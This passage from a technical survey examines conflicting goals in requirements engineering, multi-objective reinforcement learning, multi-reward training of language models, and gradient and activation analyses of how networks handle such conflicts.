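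The result is almost useless to an engineer, because it means only that the controller broke one rule or the other. Xia and colleagues recognise this, and their proofs show that the problem comes partly from the definition. They prove that, for two goals, "exactly one of the goals is met" is a boundary condition and a witness of every other boundary condition. Luo's filter, if applied strictly, would therefore discard ◇(h ∧ m) and keep this uninformative statement.

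Even unrelated goals can have a boundary condition. Suppose an agent has the goals of always keeping a door shut and always keeping a light on. "The agent does exactly one of these" contradicts the two goals together, is consistent with either one alone, and isn't their negation, since the agent could also fail at both. It passes all three tests, although the goals never conflict. By this definition almost any two goals diverge unless one follows from the other, so the existence of a boundary condition is very weak evidence of a conflict, and the circumstances it describes are what matter.

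Their second program, SemanticBC, is designed to produce more informative formulas. It searches for two runs that each break a different goal and contradict each other on only one variable at one step. For the mine pump, one run has methane and then the pump on, which breaks only the explosion goal. The other has high water and then the pump off, which breaks only the flooding goal. The program merges them into a run with high water and methane, after which one of the goals fails whether the pump is on or off. The program also reports that the conflict is about the pump, and users can restrict it to conflicts over variables that the agent controls.

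The table compares the methods. The tableau and genetic figures come from the 2018 comparison, those in the next row from Luo and colleagues, and those in the last two rows from Xia and colleagues. The groups used different computers.

| Method | Case studies with a boundary condition | Average number for the mine pump | Time for the mine pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tableaux | 10 of 16 | 2 | 9 s |
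| Genetic algorithm | 16 of 16 | 18 | 9 s |
| Genetic algorithm, filtering during the search | 10 of 16 | 1 | 61 s |
| SyntacBC | 13 of 15 | 1 (after filtering) | 0.005 s |
| SemanticBC | 11 of 15 | 5 | 0.05 s |

The genetic algorithm's perfect score is doubtful. In the two cases where SyntacBC found nothing, a load balancer and a lift controller, Xia and colleagues showed that one of the goals already follows from the others and the domain properties. Dropping that goal can't restore consistency, so no boundary condition exists for the full set. They attribute the conditions that Luo's program reported in these cases to a bug in the satisfiability checker, which the genetic algorithm also used. SemanticBC found conditions for the load balancer because it can analyze a pair of goals within the set. But it can produce too many formulas, as it did for the resource-sharing protocol, where it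 produced 262.

### Failures that the agent could avoid

A satisfiability check treats every variable alike, whether the agent controls it or not. The pump controller can't prevent methane, but it can turn on the pump when the water is high. A formula that describes the controller leaving the pump off when the water is high shows a fault in its behaviour, not a conflict between its goals.

Synthesis tools can distinguish the two. They try to construct a controller that meets a specification whatever its surroundings do. Using one such tool, Ratsy, Degiovanni and colleagues found that a controller exists that never reaches the long mine pump formula, but that no controller can guarantee avoiding the short one, ◇(h ∧ m). Only the short formula therefore explains why no controller can guarantee both goals.

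The same check would have helped with another of their results. One way to repair the mine pump is to require the pump to be on only when the water is high and there is no methane:

> □((h ∧ ¬m) → ○p)

After this change, the genetic algorithm still found 43 boundary conditions, three of them after filtering for generality, and the researchers wrote that these would need further attention and more changes to the goals. But a simple controller can now meet both goals however the water and methane behave, as long as the pump works as the domain property says. It turns the pump on if the previous step had high water and no methane, and otherwise keeps it off. The 43 formulas can only describe runs in which the controller breaks a rule that it could have followed. The tableau program found no conflicts in the repaired goals.

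Restricting SemanticBC to conflicts about variables that the agent controls doesn't fully solve the problem. Xia and colleagues give the example of a lift that must open its door at some point after a call, but only when it is at the right floor. One condition their program finds is that a call comes while the lift is elsewhere and the door never opens afterwards. The lift can't open its door at that moment, but it could travel to the floor and open it later. The genetic algorithm found a more useful formula for this lift, in which someone is always calling and the lift is never at the right floor. Xia and colleagues take this formula as a sign that the engineers may have left out the goal that the lift should eventually reach the floor after a call.

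### Ranking conflicts by likelihood

An engineer with several boundary conditions wants to deal with the most likely first, but a new project may have no records of how often the water rises and methane appears. In *Goal-Conflict Likelihood Assessment based on Model Counting*, Degiovanni, Castro and colleagues (2018) instead estimate likelihood by counting possible sequences of states. If the only restriction is □(p ∨ q), for example, each step allows three combinations of p and q, so there are 3⁴ = 81 sequences of length four.

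Their program converts the formulas into patterns for strings of symbols, which lets it count sequences of up to 1,000 steps within seconds. For each length k, it calculates:

> (sequences that fit the domain properties and first reach the boundary condition at step k) ÷ (all sequences of length k that fit the domain properties)

For ◇(h ∧ m), this share is 22% at length one, 2% at length ten, and practically zero by length 50. For the long formula, it settles at 6.2%. Degiovanni and colleagues conclude that the long formula is more likely in the long term and that engineers should deal with it first.

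That conclusion is wrong. Luo and colleagues point out that in four of the five cases in the long formula, the controller just leaves the pump off. When they removed those cases and counted again, ◇(h ∧ m) came out more likely.

The other reason is that the share for ◇(h ∧ m) falls to zero because the event is common. The count includes only sequences that reach the condition for the first time at step k, and after 50 steps nearly every sequence has already reached it. The shares for the first six steps alone add up to about 75%. Degiovanni and colleagues note that if all events are equally likely, both conditions are certain to occur eventually. For the long formula, which stays at 6.2%, the program must be counting something other than first occurrences. A sequence can reach a condition for the first time only once, so the shares for all steps can't add up to more than 100%, but 6.2% at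 each of 1,000 steps adds up to far more.

Even a correct count gives only the number of possible sequences a formula covers, not their probability. It gives the same weight to a sequence with methane at every step as to one with a single brief leak, although the first may never happen in a real mine. It also treats water and methane as unrelated unless a domain property connects them. If heavy rain tended to both raise the water and disturb the ventilation, high water and methane would coincide much more often than the count would indicate. An engineer who has even a few months of sensor readings should use those to estimate the probability instead.

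### Repairing the goals automatically

Once an engineer knows the boundary conditions, the remaining step is to change the goals. Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *ACoRe*, automate this with a program that takes the domain properties, the goals and the boundary conditions, and searches for small edits to the goals. It leaves the domain properties alone, since those describe the world. A repair has to meet three requirements:

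- The new goals are consistent with the domain properties.
- They are consistent with the boundary condition, so at least one run can reach it and still meet them.
- They stay close to the original goals.

The program measures how close the new goals are to the old ones in two ways. It counts the characters it changed, and it uses model counting to estimate the difference between the number of sequences that satisfy the old goals and the number that satisfy the new ones. This use of model counting is easier to defend than the likelihood ranking, because it compares what the two sets of goals allow and doesn't predict what will happen.

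For the mine pump, ACoRe can produce both of the repairs that Letier had earlier proposed by hand. One is the weaker flooding goal above. The other weakens the explosion goal instead, so that the pump must be off only when there is methane and the water is not high:

> □((m ∧ ¬h) → ○¬p)

When the water is high and methane is present, the first repair lets the controller leave the pump off and risk a flood, while the second makes it run the pump and risk an explosion. Each repair adds one negated variable to one goal, so they can't be ranked by how many characters they change, and someone who knows whether there are people in the mine has to choose between them.

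Carvalho and colleagues tested ACoRe on 25 specifications and obtained repairs for all of them. The versions based on genetic algorithms produced repairs similar to three of the eight that people had written. The other five attempts did not necessarily fail, because a repair that differs from the human one may still be good.

A single successful run satisfies the second requirement, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that a repair works. Suppose the program gave the pump one more step to react to high water by changing the flooding goal to □(h → ○○p). If high water and methane occur together and the methane clears by the next step, the controller can wait and then turn the pump on. That run is enough for the repair to count as resolving the conflict, but if the methane lasts one step longer, the pump again has to be both on and off.

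## Writing conflicting goals as rewards

Each repair of the mine pump's goals determines which goal takes priority, but not how much flooding is worth accepting to avoid a given risk of explosion. A reward function can express that trade-off. Reward functions come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

The standard model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that gives a number for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward n steps away by γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds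 up to 10. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action.

### One number or several

A scalar reward is a single number per step, so a designer with several goals has to combine them into that number. A vector reward keeps a separate number for each goal. A rover might get (3, −3) for a step that collects a valuable sample but drains the battery, and (0, 0) for standing still.

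Adding the two numbers gives 0 in both cases. An agent that receives only the sum can't distinguish a step that helped one goal and hurt the other from a step on which nothing happened, and neither can an engineer who reads its logs. If the operator later decides that the battery counts double, the new sums are −3 and 0, but calculating them requires the original vectors.

With separate scores, an engineer can also test for conflict by finding the best achievable score on each objective alone, then checking whether any single policy reaches all of them. If none does, the objectives conflict in that environment. A low score by itself is weaker evidence of conflict, because the agent may have learned badly.

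A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The scores of all such policies form the Pareto front, which contains the available trade-offs but doesn't determine which one to take. With a weighted sum, the agent multiplies each objective's score by a weight, adds the results, and picks the policy with the highest total. With lexicographic priority, it compares policies on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties, much like a ranked list of goals in logic.

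### A compromise that no weighting selects

Suppose an agent has to choose one of three policies:

| Policy | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If policy X scores 10 on the first objective and 0 on the second, Y scores 0 and 10, and Z scores 4 on both, all three are Pareto optimal. With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, X scores 10w, Y scores 10(1 − w) and Z always scores 4. The weighted scores of X and Y add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more, and no weighting selects Z. Lexicographic priority never selects Z either, but a rule that ranks policies by their score on their worst objective does.

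If the agent may choose between X and Y by tossing a coin, its expected scores are (5, 5), which beats Z on both objectives. Each run still leaves one objective at zero. That may not matter for a delivery robot that makes the same trip every day, but it matters a great deal for a rescue robot with one chance to help two groups of people.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested a rule that can reach compromises like Z. It chooses the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. With equal weights and an ideal of (10, 10), the largest shortfall is 3 for Z and 5 for the others, so the rule picks Z. An agent that learns with this rule may still end up with a policy that isn't Pareto optimal.

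One study used a test problem in which a submarine seeks treasure in as few steps as possible, with the most valuable treasure furthest away. It compared agents trained with 11 different weightings of these goals with a method that learns the whole set of trade-offs at once. All the methods ended with similar scores on a measure of how much of the Pareto front (the set of best possible trade-offs) they covered. The method that learns all the trade-offs at once learned much faster, but it needs a lot of memory, which makes it hard to use in large environments.

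### A task that no Markov reward captures

Suppose a rover travels back and forth between a northern and a southern site, and on each visit it either drills or takes photographs. The geologists want it to drill at one site and photograph the other, and they don't care which is which. Two of its four deterministic policies are therefore acceptable.

This is a version of the two-state counterexample that Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. No Markov reward function makes both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones:

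1. The rover moves between the sites whatever it does, so a policy's total reward is what it earns in the north plus what it earns in the south.
2. The two acceptable policies between them include drilling in the north, photographing the south, photographing the north and drilling in the south. The two unacceptable policies include the same four things.
3. The two pairs therefore have the same combined reward, so the acceptable policies can't both beat the unacceptable ones.

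Abel and colleagues consider three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of states and actions. For each definition, they prove that some combination of environment and task has no suitable Markov reward. The theorem covers finite environments, deterministic policies and deterministic rewards. The two-state example still has no suitable Markov reward if the discount factor or the effects of the actions are changed.

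In their 2026 overview, Abel and Ho restate the theorem too strongly, as if every finite environment had a task that no reward can express. An environment with one state and two actions has no such task, because the designer can reward the first action, the second, or both equally, and these three options cover every possible set of acceptable policies.

Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of the tasks but not all. Their algorithm takes a task and a model of the environment and either constructs a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. A designer could use it to find out before training that no Markov reward function can express a task, but only with a complete model and an explicit list of acceptable policies.

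### When several rewards reduce to one

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when one reward can replace several. They start with a vector reward and any rule that ranks policies by their total on each objective. They require the single reward to rank every policy, including randomised ones, exactly as the rule does, in the same environment and with the same discount factor. If any Markov reward achieves this, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. The proof goes roughly like this:

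1. For each policy, count how often it takes each action in each state, discounting later steps. A policy's total under any reward function is a linear function of these counts.
2. The rule considers only the totals on the objectives, so it treats policies with the same totals as equal. The single reward must do the same.
3. The single reward's total is therefore a linear function that stays constant whenever all the objectives' totals do. Such a function has to be a weighted sum of those totals, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

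Lexicographic priority is not a weighted sum, so no single reward reproduces it except in degenerate cases, such as when only one objective varies. The same is true of ranking policies by their worst objective and of maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another.

A single reward cannot express the worst-objective rule, which scores an agent by its lowest-scoring objective. For example, an agent may earn one point per step on whichever of two objectives it chooses. An even split is best under the rule. Any single reward that makes a random even split optimal must be equal for both choices, but then always choosing the first objective is also optimal, even though the second earns no points.

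Requiring the reward to rank every policy correctly is demanding. If the designer knows the best deterministic policy, giving the agent one point each time it takes the action that policy would take is enough to make the policy optimal. Skalse and Abate reply that agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones they do find.

In a known environment, a large enough weight on one goal can imitate giving it strict priority. Suppose one policy keeps the rover safe in 99% of runs and collects 5 samples, and another keeps it safe in 98% and collects 500. A weighted sum ranks the safer policy higher only if a safe run is worth more than 49,500 samples. If the rover moves to a site where the riskier policy collects 5,000 samples, the weight on safety must be about ten times larger.

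### What minimum levels add

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) keeps the rewards separate and gives each one a minimum total. A policy is acceptable if it reaches every minimum. Applied to the rover with γ = 0.9, Miura's numbers are rewards of (1, −1) for drilling and (0, 0) for photographs, with minimum totals of 2 and −8. The first minimum requires some drilling, and the second limits it, which leaves time for photographs.

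| Policy | Totals | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Drill at both sites | (10, −10) | No, the second total is too low |
| Photograph both sites | (0, 0) | No, the first total is too low |
| Drill only at the site it visits first | (5.26, −5.26) | Yes |
| Drill only at the site it visits second | (4.74, −4.74) | Yes |

Miura proves that minimum reward levels can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from any set of unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy has the same action counts as an unacceptable one. The proof treats the counts as coordinates in space. Deterministic policies are the corners of the region that policies can reach, and a corner never lies between other points of the region. So for each unacceptable policy, a flat surface separates it from all the acceptable ones. Each surface corresponds to one reward and its minimum, so the designer never needs more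 rewards than there are unacceptable policies.

A single reward with a minimum can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones exactly when the regions spanned by the two groups don't overlap. For the rover, the regions overlap because the point halfway between the acceptable policies is also halfway between the unacceptable ones.

Rewards built this way may not match anything the designer would recognise as a goal. The guarantee also doesn't cover randomised policies. A rover that tosses a coin on every visit averages (5, −5) and meets both minimums, although it will often drill at both sites in a row.

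### The axioms behind a single reward

The reward hypothesis, which the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed, holds that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what has to be true of an agent's preferences for this to hold. The preferences are between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. There are five axioms:

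- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of C replaces part of each.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

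Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, ranks lotteries in the same order. The first four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility u for each history such that the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a step t and any histories g and h, the fifth then gives:

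> u(t, then h) − u(t, then g) = γ(t) × (u(h) − u(g))

Rearranging this shows that u(t, then h) − γ(t) × u(h) is the same for every h. That constant is the reward for step t.

The geologists' task violates the fifth axiom. If the rover has just drilled in the north, photographing the south is better than drilling in the south, but if it has just photographed the north, drilling in the south is better. Under the axiom, an earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse which one is better.

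Lexicographic priority violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes an agent for which any chance of a disaster, however small, is worse than every safe outcome. Continuity requires some mixture of a good outcome and a disaster to be exactly as good as a mediocre safe outcome, but for this agent no such mixture exists. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that representing these preferences takes two numbers, one for the probability of staying safe and one for the ordinary reward, which matters only when the safety probabilities are equal. The agent would therefore give up 500 samples to raise its chance of staying safe from 98% to 98.0001%. They accept that goals with no room for trade-offs may be uncommon.

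They also prove that lexicographic problems have a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, whereas problems with constraints may require one that chooses some actions at random. The proof assumes that the agent discounts every objective, but in their model of disasters the agent doesn't discount safety, so the proof doesn't directly cover the case that motivates the paper.

### Is a single reward enough?

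In 2021, David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues went further than the reward hypothesis by proposing that maximising reward could account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued in reply in 2022 that several rewards are a better foundation, partly because a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical.

Defenders of a single reward can answer some of the counterexamples by enlarging the state. If the rover's state includes its previous action, the designer can give it one point whenever its action differs from the last one. The rover then earns the most points by drilling at one site and photographing the other. Bowling and colleagues point out that Abel's group published such a construction in 2022. Enlarging the state can take a lot of computation, because recording the last 20 choices between two actions creates over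 a million versions of each location.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that a larger state can handle priorities that change with circumstances, such as a battery that matters more as it runs down. It argues that minimum requirements on averages are different. For example, suppose a rover must return with at least 20% of its battery on average:

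| Choice | Average samples | Average battery on return | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5 | 20% | Yes |
| Plan B | 20 | 10% | No |
| Coin toss between A and C | 2.5 | 25% | Yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | 10 | 20% | Yes |

Plan C collects nothing and returns with 30%. The operator prefers A to B, but prefers a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C, which violates the independence axiom. Adding the rover's history to its state doesn't help, because the requirement applies to the average over many runs, which no single run's history contains.

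Bowling and colleagues respond that such constraints don't always fit their notion of a goal, so this part of the dispute is about definitions. But it is ordinary for an operator to want an average battery reserve, and calling that preference irrational doesn't help engineers build a rover that satisfies it.

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many methods with several rewards, including some that are supposed to enforce constraints, in practice optimise a weighted sum whose weights change during training. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives, including Markov rewards and linear temporal logic, and finds none that is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

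A single reward can lead to the right choices and still hide the reasons for them. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues for abandoning reward functions because maximising reward "destroys interpretability". Hidden trade-offs alone don't justify this, since an engineer can log each objective separately and combine them only for training.

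### Combining rewards for language models

Developers now often train language models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for correct answers, short answers and the right format. A common method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question and adds up the rewards for each answer. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training favours that answer.

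*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding rewards before rescaling them discards information. For example, when two answers are scored on two yes-or-no rewards and one answer earns neither, the advantages are 0.71 and −0.71 whether the other answer earns one reward or both. GDPO rescales each reward separately before adding them, which raises the advantage of an answer that earns both to 1.41.

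GDPO can still hide a conflict. If one of two answers is correct but too long and the other is short but wrong, each answer's advantages for correctness and length cancel, and both get a total of zero, as two equally good answers would. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO produces non-zero advantages for three answers when two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. But with equal weights, the separate advantages cancel exactly in this case too.

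They also find that weights are an unreliable way to set priorities. If brevity is much easier to achieve than correctness, the model often concentrates on brevity even when correctness has the larger weight. Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct enough worked better than increasing the weight on correctness.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, GDPO outperformed GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding, with up to 6.3% higher accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) later compared the two methods using four rewards, with only three training runs per method. GDPO reached higher reward during training, but GRPO matched or exceeded its accuracy on new problems.

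*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) introduces a method that builds the priority into the training step. It calculates one advantage for the main objective and another for the secondary ones. It uses both if they have the same sign, and otherwise prevents the secondary advantage from overriding the main one. Comparing the signs also identifies the answers on which the objectives disagree, so a developer could log them before the method combines the two advantages.

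## Signs of conflict in a neural network's gradients and activations

Comparing an answer's advantages under two objectives shows whether the objectives conflict over that answer. Two objectives can also conflict over how training should change the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because all the objectives share the same parameters. Researchers look for such conflicts in gradients during training. They can also look in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from an input.

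### When two gradients conflict

The gradient of an objective is a list with one number for each parameter, giving the rate at which the objective's score rises as that parameter increases. A small step in the direction of the gradient raises the score fastest. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two objectives, a step of size η along g₁ changes the second objective's score by about

> η × (g₁ · g₂)

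where g₁ · g₂ is the inner product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). If it is negative, the step that most improves the first objective worsens the second, and the gradients conflict. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions.

Suppose a network has two parameters, x and y, both starting at 0. Objective 1 is for x to equal 1, and objective 2 is for y to be one more than x. The score on each is minus half the squared error. The gradients of the scores are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their x components have opposite signs because increasing x raises the score on objective 1 but lowers it on objective 2. The inner product of the gradients is −1, and their cosine is about −0.71.

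Yu, Kumar and colleagues introduced a way to remove such conflicts, called PCGrad, in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020). It subtracts from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

> g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂ = (1, 0) + ½ (−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

The inner product of (0.5, 0.5) with g₂ is zero, so a small step in this direction no longer hurts objective 2. Treating g₂ the same way gives (0, 1), and PCGrad adds the two results to get (0.5, 1.5). Adding the original gradients would give (0, 1), which makes no progress on objective 1. A full PCGrad step takes the network to x = 0.5 and y = 1.5, which satisfies objective 2 and halves the error on objective 1. Part of the improvement comes from the longer step.

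### Conflicting gradients and compatible goals

The two objectives in this example are compatible, since x = 1 and y = 2 satisfy both. Their gradients conflict only because of the current values of x and y. If y were 1.5 and x were still 0, raising x would help both objectives, and their gradients would no longer conflict.

Incompatible goals can have gradients that agree. For example, x cannot equal both 1 and −1, but if x is currently 5, lowering it brings it closer to both. Even when two gradients conflict, some small step, such as the PCGrad step, improves both objectives unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

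Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, recorded conflicts appearing partway through training. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, for 100 steps with one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and compared four ways of combining the gradients. Two of these include "rebalancing", which reduces the influence of the longer gradient when the gradients agree.

| Update rule | Conflict rate, steps 1–66 | Conflict rate, steps 67–100 | Helpfulness reward, last 20 steps | Harmlessness reward, last 20 steps |
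|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0% | 0% | 1.15 | 1.74 |
| PCGrad | 0% | 0% | 1.17 | 1.77 |
| Rebalancing only | 0% | 12.5% | 1.49 | 2.00 |
| Rebalancing and projection | 0% | 19.1% | 1.52 | 2.01 |

The model, data and rewards were the same in every row, so whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted depended on the path training took. The conflicts appeared only in the runs that did better on both objectives, so they are a poor sign of failure. PCGrad never encountered a conflict, so it never projected a gradient and was in effect the same as the plain sum. The small differences between those two rows must be due to chance.

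### How often objectives conflict

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports conflicting gradients in 36–53% of training steps in simulated control tasks. For pairs of objectives in complex environments, including a humanoid robot and a building task with nine objectives, the rate often settled between 30% and 55%. Conflict was rarer at first, while the agent was learning skills that help with every objective, such as staying upright. The rate rose sharply as the agent approached the Pareto front.

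That rise is expected because, with two objectives, the exact gradients on the Pareto front usually point in opposite directions. Otherwise, a small step could improve both objectives.

Conflict rates are harder to interpret because two unrelated gradients would have a negative inner product about half the time. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't by itself show that the objectives oppose each other. The size of the cosine between the gradients is more informative, since a steady −0.7 indicates real opposition, while values scattered around zero may be noise.

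In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) counted conflicting pairs of reward terms in 13 robot tasks. The average ranged from 0.15 pairs for a quadcopter to 30.7 for a two-legged robot that has to move around and handle objects. They used a version of PCGrad that protects the main task. If a penalty on motor effort conflicts with the task reward, for example, this version changes only the penalty's gradient. It barely changed the quadcopter's average reward (64.2 to 64.9) but raised the two-legged robot's from 23.5 to 33.1. Across all the tasks, the improvement tended to be larger where there was more conflict, with a rank correlation of 0.74. But the number of conflicting pairs also depends on the number of reward terms, since three terms form only three pairs and ten form 45. The correlation may therefore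 partly reflect how complicated the tasks were.

Munn and colleagues also gave a running humanoid extra objectives, such as keeping its hips within a certain range of heights. Some combinations were impossible, such as using the least energy while taking the longest strides. When a combination was feasible, conflict fell during training instead of rising. This is probably because each extra objective gave a fixed bonus inside a target range, so the robot could fully satisfy a feasible combination, whereas an agent on a Pareto front can only improve on one objective by losing on another. A falling conflict rate may therefore be a sign that goals are compatible, but neither paper tests it as a way to detect compatibility.

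Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, use the conflict rate to control training. Their agent uses the rule that Shah and Jeewa tested, which focuses on the objective with the largest weighted shortfall. Followed strictly, the rule makes training unstable, because the focus jumps from one objective to another. A smoothing parameter μ softens it, and with a large μ it behaves like a weighted sum. The program lowers μ on a fixed schedule, but raises it when the share of gradient pairs in conflict, κ, exceeds a threshold τ:

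> target μ = scheduled μ + ((κ − τ) / (1 − τ)) × (maximum μ − scheduled μ)

They set τ to 0.4, so a conflict rate of 0.7 moves the target halfway from the scheduled value to the maximum.

Murillo-González and colleagues tested their method mainly on a wheeled robot that had to find objects, explore the area and limit its exposure. The full method scored 0.291 on hypervolume, a measure of how good and how varied the trade-offs are, and the best alternative scored 0.200. Removing gradient projection cut the full method's score to 0.187, but removing the conflict rate as a control signal made no measurable difference (0.295). They point out that the full method won in 50% of preference settings and the version without the signal in 37.5%, but there were only eight settings, so the difference is four wins against three.

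### Probes and patching

Gradients can be computed only for an objective that someone has written down, and they describe the next training step. Researchers therefore study a trained network's activations to learn how it handles a conflict.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input. To build one, researchers run the network on labelled examples, record the activations h at one layer, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is high for examples with some property and low for the rest. If the probe works on new examples, the layer contains information about that property, though the network may not use it.

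Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect a network's output. Researchers copy the activations from one run of the network into another and check whether the output changes. They can also copy activations between networks trained from the same starting model, whose corresponding neurons are likely to have similar roles. A cruder test, ablation, sets the chosen activations to zero.

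### Neurons shared by helpfulness and harmlessness

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, applied these methods to reward models, networks that score answers to provide the reward for training a language model. They trained each of six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families separately on helpfulness data, on harmlessness data, and on both. They ran each combination three times, producing 54 reward models.

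Training for harmlessness and training for helpfulness had opposite effects. In tests where the model should score a refusal above a dangerous answer, models trained only for harmlessness were right 95.8% of the time, those trained only for helpfulness 0.2%, and those trained for both 41.6%. When the right choice was to answer a safe request that might look unsafe, the same three groups were right 5.8%, 91.4% and 63.9% of the time.

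The researchers then listed the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on each kind of data. About half of the neurons on either list were on both. Random selections with the same number of neurons per layer overlapped by 30%, so the overlap is greater than chance. But a neuron that is highly active on any English text would also be on both lists, and random selection doesn't control for that.

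Ablating the shared neurons in the models trained on both objectives reduced accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons found on only one list reduced it by at most 1.2 points. The shared group was about twice as large as either of the others, which explains only a small part of the difference in accuracy loss.

Tanwar and Atanasova also conclude that neurons for one objective often suppress the other, because ablating helpfulness neurons in the helpful models improved their accuracy on many safety tasks. A simpler explanation is that the ablation weakened the models' preference for answering, which lowered some scores and raised others. On the tests of borderline requests, ablation reduced accuracy from 91.4% to 70.1% where the model should answer, and raised it from 11.5% to 27.5% where it should refuse. Both scores moved towards the 50%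 that guessing would give, as did nearly all the others on two-option tasks.

Patching gives more direct evidence of a conflict. The researchers took a model trained on both objectives and replaced its shared neurons' activations with those from a helpful model and, separately, with those from a harmless model. They recorded +1 if the two patches changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. The average was −0.5 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, close to zero. The shared neurons therefore seem to push the model in opposite directions on harmlessness tasks, but the study doesn't show this for helpfulness tasks in general.

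### Predicting which instruction a model will obey

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) looked for conflicts between instructions. In one example, the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, requires at least ten sentences, while the user asks for fewer than five. In other prompts, the user gave both instructions but attributed them to people with different levels of authority, such as a CEO and an intern, or a majority and a minority of professionals. Zeng ran 120,000 such prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded whether each response followed the higher-authority instruction, the other one, or neither.

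Zeng then trained linear probes to predict the outcome from the activations at the last word or symbol of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes' performance rose steeply through the early layers and levelled off around layer 10. Their AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, was above 0.89. Guessing normally gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC is less impressive than it looks because Zeng pooled the three outcomes into one score, so a probe can score well just by learning which outcome is most common. If 80% of responses had the same outcome and the rest were evenly split between the other two, a probe that ignored the activations and always predicted those proportions would score 0.85. The rise in AUC through the early layers is better evidence, since such a probe would score the same at every layer. But the probe may be detecting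 which side asked for the longer answer rather than a decision between the two. That would be enough to predict the outcome if the model tends to write long answers whoever asks for them.

Zeng also measured how much each instruction contributed to the model's choice of its first output token. The two instructions pushed in opposite directions, a sign of conflict inside the model, in 26% of the conflicts between system prompt and user and 16% of those between a majority and a minority. In these cases, the higher-authority instruction pushed towards the chosen token 11% of the time for system prompts and 72% of the time for majorities. (The paper describes the last two figures as shares of all prompts, but the 72% can't be, because the instructions pushed in opposite directions in only 16% of the majority-minority conflicts.)

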